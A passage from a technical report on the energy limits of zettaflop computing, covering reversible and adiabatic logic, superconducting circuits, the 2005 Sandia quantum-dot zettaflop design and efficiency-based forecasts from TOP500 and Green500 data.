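| 100 ns | 2.5 MHz | 1,000 | 0.1 aJ | 400 aJ | 1.6 times |

Slowing this circuit beyond about two nanoseconds makes it less efficient. Older, larger transistors leak less, so Frank warned that the best adiabatic chip might not use the smallest transistors available.

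The power supply causes further losses. It has to produce a rising and falling voltage, called a power clock, and take the energy back on every cycle. Engineers usually do this with a resonator, in which energy moves back and forth between an inductor (a coil of wire) and the capacitance of the logic. A resonator's quality factor, Q, measures how little energy it loses per cycle. According to Frank, the total saving can't exceed Q, and the losses combine as 1/Q(total) = 1/Q(logic) + 1/Q(supply).

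In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) calculated Q for copper inductors the same size as the logic beneath them, on a one-square-centimetre chip that would conventionally use 100 watts at 1 gigahertz. He got about 6 for a zigzag wire and 13 for a spiral, even assuming nothing else lost energy. With a Q of 13, the 38-fold saving in the table would shrink to about tenfold. The inductors are hard to improve because almost as much current flows into a reversible chip as into the conventional one it replaces. The saving comes from recycling that current, so the resonator has to handle the chip's full power.

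Any irreversible step left in the design also dissipates a lot of energy. To avoid losses, a circuit must never turn a transistor on while there is a voltage across it, or off while current flows through it. Frank notes that a circuit that follows these rules cannot erase information. According to *RENESIS* (2026), a circuit that breaks them discharges the capacitor in the conventional way, so an erasure dissipates as much energy as an ordinary switching event. In the worked example that is 320 attojoules, about 110,000 times the Landauer limit. If one switching event in 20 is irreversible, total energy use can't fall by more than a factor of 20, however slowly the rest of the circuit runs. *RENESIS* presents a design tool that converts an ordinary circuit into any of eight energy-recovering styles and tracks energy use at each stage.

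Some designs accept a few of these losses in exchange for simpler or faster circuits. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, simulated one such design in a modern manufacturing process and found three losses that slower ramps do not remove:

- The transistor that returns charge to the supply shuts off before the output has fallen to zero, so the remaining charge goes to ground.
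- Both of a gate's complementary outputs begin to charge before the circuit settles on one of them, and the charge on the other is lost.
- In more complex gates, charge gets trapped between transistors and leaks into the output at the wrong time.

The largest saving was about 5 times, for a single buffer gate at 100 megahertz. A small multiplier reached 4.9 times at the same speed, but a 4-bit comparator reached only 2.1 times, at 500 megahertz. These figures apply only if every conventional gate switches on every cycle. Real gates switch less often, so the true advantage would be smaller.

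The savings also exclude the clock generator's own power use. Łukowski and colleagues designed a generator that runs at 3 gigahertz, draws about 1.3 milliwatts when idle and can drive around 1,000 gates without much distortion. That is roughly 0.4 femtojoules per gate per cycle, while a buffer gate used about 0.1 femtojoules at its best combination of energy and speed. These figures come from different voltages and clock speeds, but they suggest that the generator could easily use more energy than the logic saves.

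### What engineers have built and measured

Frank and other students at MIT designed reversible chips in the late 1990s. The chips worked, but Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show*, reports that extra components and longer circuit paths used up part of the energy the chips saved. DeBenedictis counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many of these chips performed as expected, but nobody scaled one up into a product.

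Much of the evidence for large savings comes from simulations. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) modelled a circuit that applies Bennett's compute-and-undo sequence to nearly standard logic gates, and found a saving of about 10 times. The largest figures come from Sandia National Laboratories and concern 2LAL, a family of circuits that Frank helped to develop before he worked there. In a simulation of one of Sandia's older manufacturing processes, 2LAL cut the energy lost per transistor from more than 10 femtojoules per cycle to 2 attojoules. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* puts the saving at up to 5,000 times, and at more than 99 percent after allowing for the extra circuitry.

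The gain is so large partly because the old process was inefficient. Two attojoules is about 480 kT, nearly seven times the 70 kT that ordinary logic would need at DeBenedictis's noise limit. The simulated circuit uses less energy than today's transistors, whose gates take about 5 attojoules to switch, but it would not bring a zettaflop machine below 30 megawatts.

Sandia has also made a 2LAL chip, a 2-millimetre die with a 720-stage shift register, which passes bits along a line. The laboratory was still testing the chip when Sandia News described it, and the article gives no measured energy saving. Sandia has also designed, but not built, a resonator to recover more than 99.9 percent of the signal energy. That would be a great improvement on DeBenedictis's copper inductors.

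In August 2025 Vaire tested its Ice River chip, which used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The chip combines reversible logic with a resonator on the same piece of silicon, which Frank, who now works at Vaire, says no earlier chip had done. The company had announced a 50 percent saving that May, but Kahn found that this figure came from a simulation of the resonator alone and that nobody had independently verified it.

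Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of an EE Times report, gives separate results for two parts of the chip. At 500 megahertz, the resonator cut the energy needed to drive a set of plain capacitors by a factor of 1.77 and an adder by a factor of 1.41. The simulation had predicted a factor of 2. A factor of 1.41 is a saving of 29 percent, so Science News's figure probably refers to the adder. The company supplied all these results, and neither article cites an independent measurement.

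It is also unclear how good the conventional baseline was. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, Vaire compared its resonator with a standard driver that sent square-edged signals to the test structures. Neal Anderson, a computer engineer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had told Kahn that the significant result would be a reversible chip that beat a conventional one with a standard circuit style and a conventional clock. An adder designed for ordinary signals might use fewer transistors and less energy than a reversible one driven in the ordinary way. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, said in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy* that the team had concentrated on the resonator and left the logic simple and unoptimised.

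Even if the 1.41-fold saving applied to every part of a zettaflop machine, the 3.75 gigawatts estimated for conventional processors would fall only to about 2.7 gigawatts. Vaire has shown that a chip can recover energy using its own power supply, but the saving is still far too small to change what a laboratory can afford.

### Superconducting logic

Superconducting circuits need much less energy to switch. A superconductor carries current without resistance, and its basic switch is the Josephson junction, two pieces of superconductor separated by a thin barrier. One type of circuit, the adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron, stores a bit as the direction of a current around a loop, which is set by gradually raising a control current. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2013 measurement of 10 zeptojoules (10^-20 joules) for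 this kind of logic and a 2019 adder for 8-bit numbers that used 24 kT per junction. At 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, 24 kT is 1.4 zeptojoules, half the room-temperature Landauer limit.

These figures leave out the refrigerator. Even an ideal one needs 70 joules of work to remove a joule of heat at 4.2 kelvin. DeBenedictis's company, Zettaflops, puts the figure for real cryocoolers at 250 to 1,000 joules. At that rate, the adder would use 0.35 to 1.4 attojoules per junction, including cooling. A modern transistor gate takes about 4 to 14 times as much energy to switch, but room-temperature logic at the noise limit would need only 0.29 attojoules. Superconducting logic could still use less energy in practice, since nobody knows how to build transistors that work at that limit.

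Refrigeration also reduces the advantage of a memory device reported in October 2026. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a superconducting bit that uses an estimated five times the physical minimum energy to flip at 4 kelvin, with a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Applying Zettaflops's range for refrigeration reduces that advantage to between 1,000-fold and 4,000-fold and raises the bit's energy to 17 to 67 times the room-temperature Landauer limit. That would still be an excellent result for a whole memory, but the estimate covers only a single bit, without the wiring and control circuits a memory needs.

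Superconducting memory also takes up a lot of space. The commercial process DeBenedictis uses as an example has wires at least 0.8 micrometres wide and 1 micrometre apart. At those dimensions, a storage loop and the gap to its neighbour need about 13 square micrometres, so a square centimetre holds around a megabyte at most. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take about 10,000 square metres of chips. Finer processes would reduce this area. A machine could also keep most of its data in conventional memory outside the refrigerator, but it would then have to move the data in and out.

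Current work on cold electronics aims mainly at controlling quantum computers, whose processors have to be cold anyway. Sandia is developing circuits in which single units of magnetic flux travel along superconducting lines and interact without a clock. It has made a test chip for a reversible memory cell of this kind and was still testing it when Sandia News reported on it.

DeBenedictis proposes combining superconductors with ordinary transistors. His power supply uses kinetic inductors, superconducting wires that store energy in the motion of their charge carriers and can store more of it per unit area than a coil. In his simulation, the supply recycled 29 thirtieths of the energy, a thirtyfold saving. Running the transistors at 0.4 volts instead of 1, which he considers possible at low temperature, would reduce energy use by another factor of six. The combined saving, a factor of about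 190, would still be less than the lowest estimate of the overhead for cooling to 4 kelvin.

At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, an ideal refrigerator needs about three joules of work to remove one joule of heat. Some superconductors work at that temperature, and DeBenedictis cites one inductor with a Q of 1,172. DARPA, the American defence research agency, is also funding conventional transistors for 77 kelvin, aiming for 25 times more performance per watt. But DeBenedictis doesn't expect kinetic inductors to help large AI chips soon. He estimates that converting one of Nvidia's B200s would take hundreds of inductor layers, compared with one or two for a chip that controls a quantum computer.

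### Decades without a product

In 1984 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, recommended using reversible logic to cut the energy use of chips. No commercial processor has used it since. Sceptics blame complicated control circuits, leakage, leftover losses, larger chips, slow operation and poor design tools. Noise is also a problem, because a gate's load on the power clock changes with its data, which disturbs the voltage that every other gate depends on. DeBenedictis suggests damping these disturbances with resistors, and his simulation includes the energy lost in the resistors.

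He describes the field's history as a potential "infinite loop", in which funders treat each of these problems as an acceptable risk and pay for another test chip that gets no further than the last. In his view, the real obstacle was the inductor. He mentions a rule of thumb that customers will abandon an established technology only for one ten times better. A copper spiral with a Q of 13 leaves almost no room for other losses before the improvement falls below tenfold, and a zigzag wire with a Q of 6 can't reach that threshold.

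Proponents reply that there was little reason to try harder while ordinary chips kept improving. Kahn reports that the energy needed for a computation used to halve every 1.6 years, so any advantage of a reversible chip would soon have disappeared. That improvement has slowed, and according to Sandia News, the switching energy of transistor gates should fall by only about another factor of two. AI has also created a large market for chips that do many similar calculations in parallel. Vaire's chief executive, Rodolfo Rosini, argues that slow circuits are much less of a problem for such work, because more cores can make up for them.

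This is a good answer to the objection about speed, but not to the one about cost. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that placing cooler chips closer together can compensate for their slowness but makes the system more expensive. Software may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because Earley plans to keep the reversible logic inside the chip so that existing programs can run on it unchanged.

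FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates of up to a 4,000-fold gain and says Vaire hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Vaire says it has a "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years". DeBenedictis thinks the company is much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but that it still has "a challenge ahead". Vaire will put more effort into the logic of its second chip and aim to compete on speed, power and area together, which Ice River was not designed to do.

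## The Sandia design for a zettaflop machine

In 2005 Erik DeBenedictis published a design for a zettaflop computer that would fit inside a cube 2.29 metres on a side. Its arithmetic units could together do about 2.1 zettaflops, but on the climate model he designed it for, the machine would average only 325 exaflops because the units would spend most of their time waiting for one another. The design also needs a kind of molecular logic that nobody has yet built.

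According to *Zettaflops* (2007), the project grew out of workshops that Thomas Sterling began in the mid-1990s to consider whether a petaflop computer was feasible. In 1994 a petaflop was 10,000 times the speed of existing machines, according to *Workshop on the Frontiers of Extreme Computing*, DeBenedictis's (2005) opening slides for a later meeting. By 2004 a petaflop machine was close, so the organisers raised the goal to a zettaflop, which *Zettaflops* described as a million times the speed likely by the end of the decade.

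About 30 people attended the first of the new workshops, in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 12 October 2004. Zettaflops' *The Path to Extreme Supercomputing* lists talks by Philip Jones of Los Alamos National Laboratory on climate models, Michael Frank on reversible logic and Craig Lent of the University of Notre Dame on quantum dots. DeBenedictis's design combines all three subjects. He had just finished working on the 40-teraflop Red Storm and wanted to know whether its $100 million budget could ever buy a computer fast enough for the climate modellers.

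The goals listed in the 2005 workshop's findings are climate, nuclear fusion, microbiology, drug synthesis and the analysis of very large networks of knowledge. The 2007 findings add personalised medicine, astrophysics, materials science and policy modelling. Neither list includes simulating a brain, though the 2007 findings also mention biology as a source of ideas for efficient circuits.

### How a climate model came to need a zettaflop

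The figure of one zettaflop came from a study by Robert Malone of Los Alamos and colleagues. They started from the climate models of the day and multiplied the computing speed by a factor for each improvement that climate scientists wanted. DeBenedictis set out the sequence in his slides:

| Improvement | Factor | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (a cluster of 100 processors at 5 percent efficiency) | – | 10 gigaflops |
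| Finer grid | 10,000 | 100 teraflops |
| Processes missing from the model | 100 | 10 petaflops |
| Better treatment of processes already in it | 100 | 1 exaflop |
| Longer runs | 100 | 100 exaflops |
| Several scenarios | 10 | 1 zettaflop |

The factor for the finer grid could be anything from 1,000 to 100,000, which puts the final figure between 100 exaflops and 10 zettaflops. DeBenedictis took the middle value.

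The physics alone requires an exaflop. The last two factors depend on how long the scientists are willing to wait. A run that covers 100 times as many years needs a faster computer only if it must finish in the same time as before, and ten scenarios can run one after another or on ten machines.

DeBenedictis turned the factors into a specific model of the atmosphere. It would have 300 layers of cells 15 kilometres across, with each cell divided into a 10-by-10 grid to resolve clouds, and it would track 100 chemicals. It would simulate 10,000 years in 10-minute steps, long enough to find the state the climate settles into. Running ten scenarios would take about 4.3 × 10^26 operations. A zettaflop computer could do that in five days, and an exaflop computer in about 14 years.

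### Logic made from the positions of electrons

DeBenedictis chose a technology called quantum-dot cellular automata. A quantum dot is a tiny site that can hold an electron. Each cell has four dots at the corners of a square and two electrons that can move between them. The electrons repel each other, so they settle at opposite corners. The two possible diagonals stand for 0 and 1.

Cells can compute without any current flowing between them, because the electrons in one cell push on those in the next. Gautam and Blair (2025), in *Variational Quantum Eigensolver Models of Molecular Quantum Dot Cellular Automata*, describe three basic circuits:

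- **Wire.** In a row of cells, each takes the same value as its neighbour, so a bit passes down the row.
- **Inverter.** Two cells placed diagonally tend to take opposite values, which turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0.
- **Majority gate.** A cell with three inputs takes the value that at least two of them share. Fixing one input at 0 makes the gate an AND, and fixing it at 1 makes it an OR.

A majority gate, like an ordinary AND gate, loses information. Lent's group at Notre Dame proposed making such circuits reversible with a clock signal that sweeps forward across the cells to calculate, then retreats to undo the calculation. But according to DeBenedictis, a circuit cannot start its next calculation while the signal is still retreating.

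DeBenedictis assumed a quantum-dot gate that switches in 80 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds) and uses 1.2 × 10^-24 joules, about 1/2,400 of the Landauer limit at room temperature. The chip industry's table listed a best switching time of 30 picoseconds for ordinary transistors, nearly 400 times as long, and an energy more than three million times as high. But the quantum-dot figures came from theoretical papers by Lent and his colleague John Timler, while the chip industry had decades of experience manufacturing transistors.

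Noise makes it hard to run the cells at room temperature. Two neighbouring cells have more energy when they hold different bits than when they hold the same bit, and this difference, the kink energy, keeps thermal noise from flipping a bit. DeBenedictis's design uses a kink energy of 0.5 electronvolts (8 × 10^-20 joules). That is 97 kT at 60 kelvin, above the 70 kT he required for ordinary logic, but only 19 kT at room temperature. Gautam and Blair say that molecular cells could work at room temperature, yet the one-nanometre cell in their model has a kink energy of only about 11 kT there. At that energy, by the simple formula for thermal errors, noise would flip roughly one bit in 90,000.

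### A program that searched for a design

DeBenedictis and Camp (2004), in *Beyond Petascale Computing*, estimated that a zettaflop machine made of ordinary processors would cost a trillion dollars and need ten times the power output of the Hoover Dam. Custom chips would reduce this to $10 billion and 100 megawatts, still about 100 times their budget. They therefore looked for another technology, considering only digital devices that suited floating-point arithmetic, allowed something like ordinary programming and had published performance figures.

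DeBenedictis wrote a program to find out what such a device could do. He gave it the speed, size and energy use of the gates, the properties of the chip packaging and a formula for the running time of the climate model. The program then searched as follows:

1. It started with the full climate model and worked down through smaller versions.
2. For each version, it tried different numbers of atmospheric cells per processor, processors per chip and power levels.
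3. It rejected a design if the circuits did not fit on the chip, the chip overheated, the yearly cost exceeded the budget or the model ran too slowly.
4. It printed the first design that passed and stopped.

The result is the design that handles the largest version of the problem, which is not necessarily the cheapest or fastest machine.

A simplified version of the running-time formula shows what the program had to balance. Suppose each processor handles a cube of n × n × n atmospheric cells. The time for one step of the model is:

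T = 6n^2 × C × t + n^3 × F/R

Here C is the number of bytes that each cell on the surface of the cube sends, t is the time to send a byte, F is the number of operations per cell and R is the processor's speed. The first term is the time spent on communication, which grows with the surface of the cube, and the second is the time spent on arithmetic, which grows with its volume. A processor with 1,000 cells has 600 cell faces to communicate across, or 0.6 per cell, while one with a single cell has six. Spreading the model over more processors therefore shortens the arithmetic but makes communication a larger share of the total time.

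At first no design passed, because the reversible chips that researchers were working towards would have run the existing climate model too slowly to be useful. DeBenedictis changed both the chips and the model to reach what he called in his slides "One Barely Plausible Solution". He used the fastest device in the literature, ran its logic at full speed and its memory at a tenth of that, and replaced general-purpose processors with special-purpose circuits. He also divided the climate model much more finely, so that each small cloud cell could have its own processor.

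| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Logic | Molecular quantum-dot cells at 60 kelvin |
| Chips | 77,600, each 11.8 millimetres on a side |
| Processing nodes | 437,000 per chip, 33.9 billion in all |
| Cells of atmosphere | 67.8 billion, two per node |
| Power used by the chips | 742 kilowatts |
| Power used by refrigeration | 2.97 megawatts |
| Power at the wall | 7.42 megawatts |
| Power from the electricity company | 14.8 megawatts |

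An ordinary, irreversible machine at the noise limit would need about 64 megawatts in its logic for the same peak speed. The refrigeration figure is optimistic, though, because it is exactly four times the power of the chips, the least an ideal refrigerator could use at 60 kelvin. The wall-power figure is twice the combined power of the chips and refrigeration, so it may include some allowance for a real refrigerator, but DeBenedictis gives no breakdown.

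### Peak and sustained speed

One floating-point operation takes 200 gate delays, or 16 picoseconds, so each node can do 62.5 billion operations a second. In each step of the model, a node does 1.25 million operations for each of its two cells, which takes 40 microseconds for both. In that time the 33.9 billion nodes together do 8.5 × 10^16 operations, a speed of about 2.1 zettaflops.

The whole step takes 260 microseconds, however:

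| Part of the step | Microseconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 40 | 15% |
| Waiting for synchronisation | 185 | 71% |
| Combining a result from all nodes and returning it to them | 35 | 14% |

Sending data between neighbouring cells takes another 5 microseconds, which the 260-microsecond total doesn't include, so it must overlap with another step. Dividing 8.5 × 10^16 operations by 260 microseconds gives roughly the 325 exaflops that DeBenedictis reports. At that speed, one 10,000-year scenario would take about 38 hours and all ten about 16 days.

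Faster arithmetic would hardly help. Even if the nodes calculated instantly, each step would still involve 220 microseconds of waiting, and the machine would average 385 exaflops. To sustain a zettaflop, it would have to finish each step in 85 microseconds, so the waiting would have to fall to 45 microseconds. A program that did ten times as much arithmetic between synchronisations would also exceed a zettaflop, averaging about 1.4 zettaflops.

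Any very large computer has this problem if its processors must regularly wait for each other. Averaging 15 percent of peak is not a bad result, since LineShine reaches less than 1 percent of its peak on the data-heavy HPCG test. A brain simulation also runs in steps, with neurons exchanging signals between steps, so sustained speed matters more for it than peak speed.

Others at the workshops shared this concern. Sterling, DeBenedictis and Bailey (2005), in *Summary Findings of the Workshop on the Frontiers of Extreme Computing*, warned that Amdahl's law could be fatal to some applications on machines with several hundred thousand processors. Amdahl's law holds that the part of a job that cannot run in parallel limits the speed of the whole, however many processors share the rest. The Sandia machine would have 33.9 billion nodes. Conventional chips would need even more parallelism, about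 a trillion arithmetic units at ordinary clock speeds, according to DeBenedictis, Sterling and Bailey (2007) in *Summary Findings of the Workshop on the Frontiers of Extreme Computing 2007*. Programmers at the time were already struggling with 100,000 parallel threads.

### Checking the figures

The largest discrepancy is in the cost. In one table, DeBenedictis prices the system at $9,000 per chip, including all overheads, which comes to about $700 million for 77,600 chips. The program's output gives a capital cost of $23.3 million, or $300 per chip. Its yearly cost is about $26.5 million, made up of 30 percent of the capital cost plus $19.5 million for electricity. At $9,000 per chip, the yearly cost would be about $229 million. At $700 million, the machine would cost seven times as much as Red Storm, but that is still well within the $10 billion that DeBenedictis thought a major international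 project could spend.

Signal delay is a more basic problem. Quantum-dot circuits use rows of cells, which pass a bit along, in place of wires. DeBenedictis writes that signals in such a row travel at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, but his table of parameters gives a speed 20 times higher. The slower speed fits the rest of the design better. At that speed, a signal travels 2.4 nanometres in one gate delay of 80 femtoseconds, which is plausible for cells about a nanometre wide. At the higher speed, each cell would have to pass the signal on by 48 nanometres.

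He allowed for this delay over long distances but ignored it inside the nodes. Each node takes up a square about 18 micrometres on a side. At the slower speed, a signal would need 0.6 nanoseconds to cross it, 37 times as long as a floating-point operation. Data from the far side of a node's memory would therefore arrive much too late to keep the arithmetic unit busy. At the faster speed, the crossing would still take nearly twice as long as an operation. A designer could hide some of this delay by fetching data early, but the estimate of 40 microseconds of arithmetic per step still looks optimistic, and so does the 2.1 zettaflops that depends on it.

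The machine's power also doesn't depend much on the tiny switching energy that makes the device attractive. At 325 exaflops, with 20,000 gate operations in each floating-point operation, switching would use about 8 watts of the machine's 742 kilowatts. DeBenedictis lists a static power of 2 × 10^-10 watts, which a device uses even when idle. If that figure is per gate, the floating-point units alone would use 170 kilowatts of static power. Nobody has measured the device, and a modest error in its static power would change the machine's total power far more than a large error in its switching energy.

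Some of the inputs printed in the table cannot be right. A gate half a micrometre wide would make one chip's floating-point units about 20 times larger than the chip. The table also assumes air cooling, but the nitrogen in air is frozen at 60 kelvin, so the machine would need something like cold helium.

The machine also has very little memory for its speed. The climate model stores 6,170 numbers for each atmospheric cell, or about 3.3 petabytes in total at eight bytes per number. Participants in the 2007 workshop wanted 400 petabytes for an exaflop machine, and at the same ratio a 325-exaflop machine would need about 40,000 times as much memory as the Sandia design has. The climate model can run with so little memory because in each step it does around 200 operations on every number it stores, but a program with more data and less arithmetic would not fit.

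DeBenedictis called the specific solution "probably not meaningful" because it rested on arbitrary trade-offs, but he hoped others would find the method useful. An earlier output of the program supports his caution. In September 2004, DeBenedictis and Camp showed a design with 211,000 chips in a 1.53-metre cube, running a code named CTH at 768 exaflops. DeBenedictis's slides of May 2005 give exactly the same figures under the title "Atmosphere Simulation at a Zettaflops". They imply only about 2,000 operations per cell in each step, compared with 1.25 million in his paper's climate model.

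### Quantum dots and the workshops since 2005

The findings of the 2005 workshop suggested that reversible quantum-dot logic could reach a zettaflop. According to the findings, IBM and America's National Science Foundation agreed to support more research on reversible logic. In his closing slides, *Workshop on the Frontiers of Extreme Computing Overall Outbrief*, DeBenedictis (2005) wrote that the idea "deserves more investigation". He also cautioned that reversible logic would need clocks a thousand times slower, although his own design runs the logic as fast as the device allows.

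Two years later the mood was more sceptical. Stan Williams of Hewlett-Packard told the next workshop that a zettaflop system, if one ever existed, was "surely many decades in the future". His abstract appears in the workshop's programme, *Frontiers of Extreme Computing 2007* (DeBenedictis, 2008), where Steve Scott, chief technology officer of the supercomputer maker Cray, also says he has no clue how to reach a zettaflop. DeBenedictis and colleagues reported a consensus that an exaflop was a reasonable ten-year goal but that small improvements to existing technology would not lead to a zettaflop. That would take either profound changes in architecture or a new kind of device, and nobody had demonstrated a device that could get around the power limits of ordinary logic.

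That was the last workshop under the Zettaflops name. The later meetings Zettaflops lists are mostly about computers for spacecraft, and by 2020 its technical work was on cold transistor circuits for controlling quantum computers.

Quantum-dot cells work on a small scale. Walus (2026), in *Polarization waves in open-barrier quantum-dot cellular automata*, cites cells and gates made from aluminium islands and from silicon implanted with phosphorus. Other researchers have made wires and an OR gate from dangling bonds, which are sites on a silicon surface where an atom has one fewer bond than usual. Walus cites only designs for the molecular cells that the Sandia machine needs. Gautam and Blair describe their modelling as preparation for a technology that can place such molecules precisely enough on a surface.

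Of the atomic-scale approaches, dangling bonds are the most advanced. In *Silicon Dangling Bond Quantum Dot Devices*, Wolkow, Livadaru and Pitters (2025) report that they can now make error-free groups of more than 100 dangling bonds, which must stay sealed in a vacuum. By comparison, the Sandia design has 33.9 billion floating-point units, each with 25,000 gates.

Climate science has meanwhile made progress on ordinary hardware. Eos' *Modeling Earth Systems at a Quintillion Calculations per Second* describes SCREAM, a model for exaflop machines that simulates the whole globe at kilometre-scale resolution. That is close to the 1.5-kilometre cloud cells DeBenedictis planned, although his zettaflop also had to cover chemistry, ten scenarios and 10,000 years of climate.

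Conventional chips have also become more energy-efficient than the workshops forecast. In 2007 the participants expected a fairly conventional exaflop machine to draw between 40 and 250 megawatts, but LineShine needs about 19 megawatts per exaflop.

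## Reaching a zettaflop in double precision with conventional chips

A zettaflop machine built with the chips in today's exascale supercomputers would draw between 16 and 38 gigawatts. Engineers would have to make FP64 arithmetic about 14 times more energy-efficient than the current record to run the machine on one gigawatt, and about 136 times more efficient to run it on 100 megawatts. At the average rate of progress since 2020, those gains would take about 15 and 29 years, respectively. Progress since 2022 has been much slower than that average, so forecasts of a zettaflop by 2027 or 2035 now look far too optimistic.

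### The power of today's machines

Five machines have reached an exaflop on HPL. The table scales their TOP500 scores and power draw up to a zettaflop, assuming that several hundred copies of each could be connected with no loss of efficiency.

| Machine | HPL score (exaflops) | Power (MW) | Gigaflops per watt | Power at a zettaflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 42.2 | 52.1 | 19.2 GW |
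| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 29.7 | 60.9 | 16.4 GW |
| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 24.6 | 55.0 | 18.2 GW |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 38.7 | 26.2 | 38.2 GW |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1.000 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 15.8 GW |

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power for even the JUPITER version would cost almost $14 billion a year.

Some smaller machines are more efficient. The Green500, a companion to the TOP500 list, ranks supercomputers by gigaflops per watt, and KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse in France, leads it with 73.28. At that efficiency, a zettaflop machine would draw 13.6 gigawatts. But KAIROS has about a three-hundredth of JUPITER's speed, and TOP500 (2026) notes that efficiency tends to fall slightly as machines get larger. JUPITER, which uses the same Nvidia chips, is 14 percent less efficient.

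Size may not explain all of that difference. The list gives KAIROS a score of 3.05 petaflops and a power of 46 kilowatts, or 66 gigaflops per watt. The record of 73.28 probably comes from a separate run that the operators tuned for efficiency.

### How long the improvement would take

The Green500 record stood at 26.2 gigaflops per watt in November 2020 (TOP500, 2020). By November 2022 it was 65.09, set by Henri, a machine at the Flatiron Institute in New York that ranked only 405th for speed (TOP500, 2022). KAIROS took the record in November 2025 (TOP500, 2025) and still held it a year later.

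The forecast depends heavily on which of these years one uses. Efficiency doubled about every 1.5 years between 2020 and 2022, but at the pace since then it would take 23 years to double. Over all six years, it doubled every 4.0 years on average.

| Power limit | Gigaflops per watt needed | Gain over KAIROS | Years at the 2020–22 rate | Years at the 2020–26 rate | Years at the 2022–26 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
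| 1 GW | 1,000 | 14 times | 6 | 15 | 88 |
| 500 MW | 2,000 | 27 times | 7 | 19 | 112 |
| 100 MW | 10,000 | 136 times | 11 | 29 | 166 |

The six-year average is probably the best guide of the three. Measuring from June 2018, when the record was 18.4 gigaflops per watt, gives almost the same result, a doubling every 4.2 years. The slowest rate may partly reflect timing, because all ten leaders of the June 2026 Green500 use chips that were already on the market by the end of 2023 (Nvidia's H100 or GH200, or AMD's MI300A). A new generation could bring another jump.

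But the improvement can't continue indefinitely. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the ceiling for CMOS, extended to 64 bits, is about 18,000 gigaflops per watt. A 100-megawatt zettaflop machine would have to reach more than half of that across the whole system, including its memory, network and cooling. The one-gigawatt machine would need only about an eighteenth.

### Fewer new supercomputers

The November 2026 TOP500 list had 27 new systems, the fewest since the list began in 1993. A year earlier there were 45, according to The Next Platform. The combined score of all 500 machines rose by 4.4 percent in six months to 19.57 exaflops, Tom's Hardware reports. At that rate, the total would take eight years to double.

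A single list can mislead about the trend, though. In November 2020, TOP500 (2020) also reported the fewest new entries on record and a flattening growth curve, but the combined score grew eightfold over the next six years, from 2.43 exaflops. Most of that growth came from the largest machines. The score needed to get onto the list only about doubled, from 1.32 to 2.86 petaflops.

The record for a single machine has grown more slowly than the total. Fugaku, the Japanese machine that led the list in 2020, scores 442 petaflops. LineShine is five times as fast, so the record has doubled every 2.6 years. If that rate continued, a single machine would reach a zettaflop around 2049.

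TOP500 attributes the shortage of new machines to AI companies buying up the hardware. Memory and other components have become hard to get, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). The list may also understate the growth. China is said to have built several exascale supercomputers before LineShine appeared, according to *U.S. "El Capitan" achieves third consecutive top spot in supercomputer speed rankings* (2025), from Japan's science and technology agency, JST.

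### Forecasts from China, Intel, AMD and Japan

The most detailed forecast comes from China's National University of Defense Technology. In *Moving from exascale to zettascale computing* (2018), Liao, Lu and colleagues expected 2 to 3 exaflops by 2025, 50 to 80 exaflops by 2030 and a zettaflop by the end of 2035. Their zettaflop is a peak FP64 speed, not a benchmark score, and the machine would draw about 100 megawatts.

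Their first milestone was about right. El Capitan's peak is 2.8 exaflops, although it reached only 1.8 on HPL. The second looks very unlikely, because the fastest machine's peak would have to rise 18- to 29-fold in four years. To meet the 2035 target, efficiency would have to double every 15 months from now on, faster than it did even between 2020 and 2022.

Liao and colleagues were too pessimistic about the power needs of exascale machines, which they thought would be "unbearable" if designers kept to silicon and mainstream architectures. The goal at the time was 20 to 30 megawatts, and Frontier and El Capitan both draw less than 30.

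Intel was much more ambitious. In October 2021 its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, told The Next Platform that reaching zettascale in 2027 was "a huge internal initiative". In *Interview with Intel's Raja Koduri* (Cutress, 2022), Koduri, the head of Intel's accelerated computing group, confirmed that "zettascale" meant one machine doing one zettaflop in 64-bit arithmetic, not low-precision arithmetic or the combined speed of many machines.

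Koduri had sketched the plan on a notepad in a bar, and ServeTheHome's *Raja’s Chip Notes Lay Out Intel’s Path to Zettascale* published it. He started from Aurora, which Intel was then building and expected to exceed 2 exaflops, and multiplied by four improvements:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| Chip architecture | 16 |
| Lower voltages and better cooling | 2 |
| Less energy spent moving data | 3 |
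| Manufacturing process and packaging | 5 |

Together they would multiply performance by 480, to 960 exaflops, within about 50 megawatts. Koduri acknowledged that the plan was risky and that Intel had not yet invented everything it needed. He also told Cutress that improving the existing node design could give a factor of 10, or perhaps 20 to 30 with every available technology. The rest would have to come from redesigning the whole system.

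The plan's starting point turned out to be too high. Aurora has a peak of 1.98 exaflops but reaches 1.01 exaflops on HPL, and it is the least efficient of the five exascale machines. A zettaflop in 50 megawatts would require 765 times Aurora's measured efficiency, which is slightly above the CMOS ceiling implied by Ho and colleagues.

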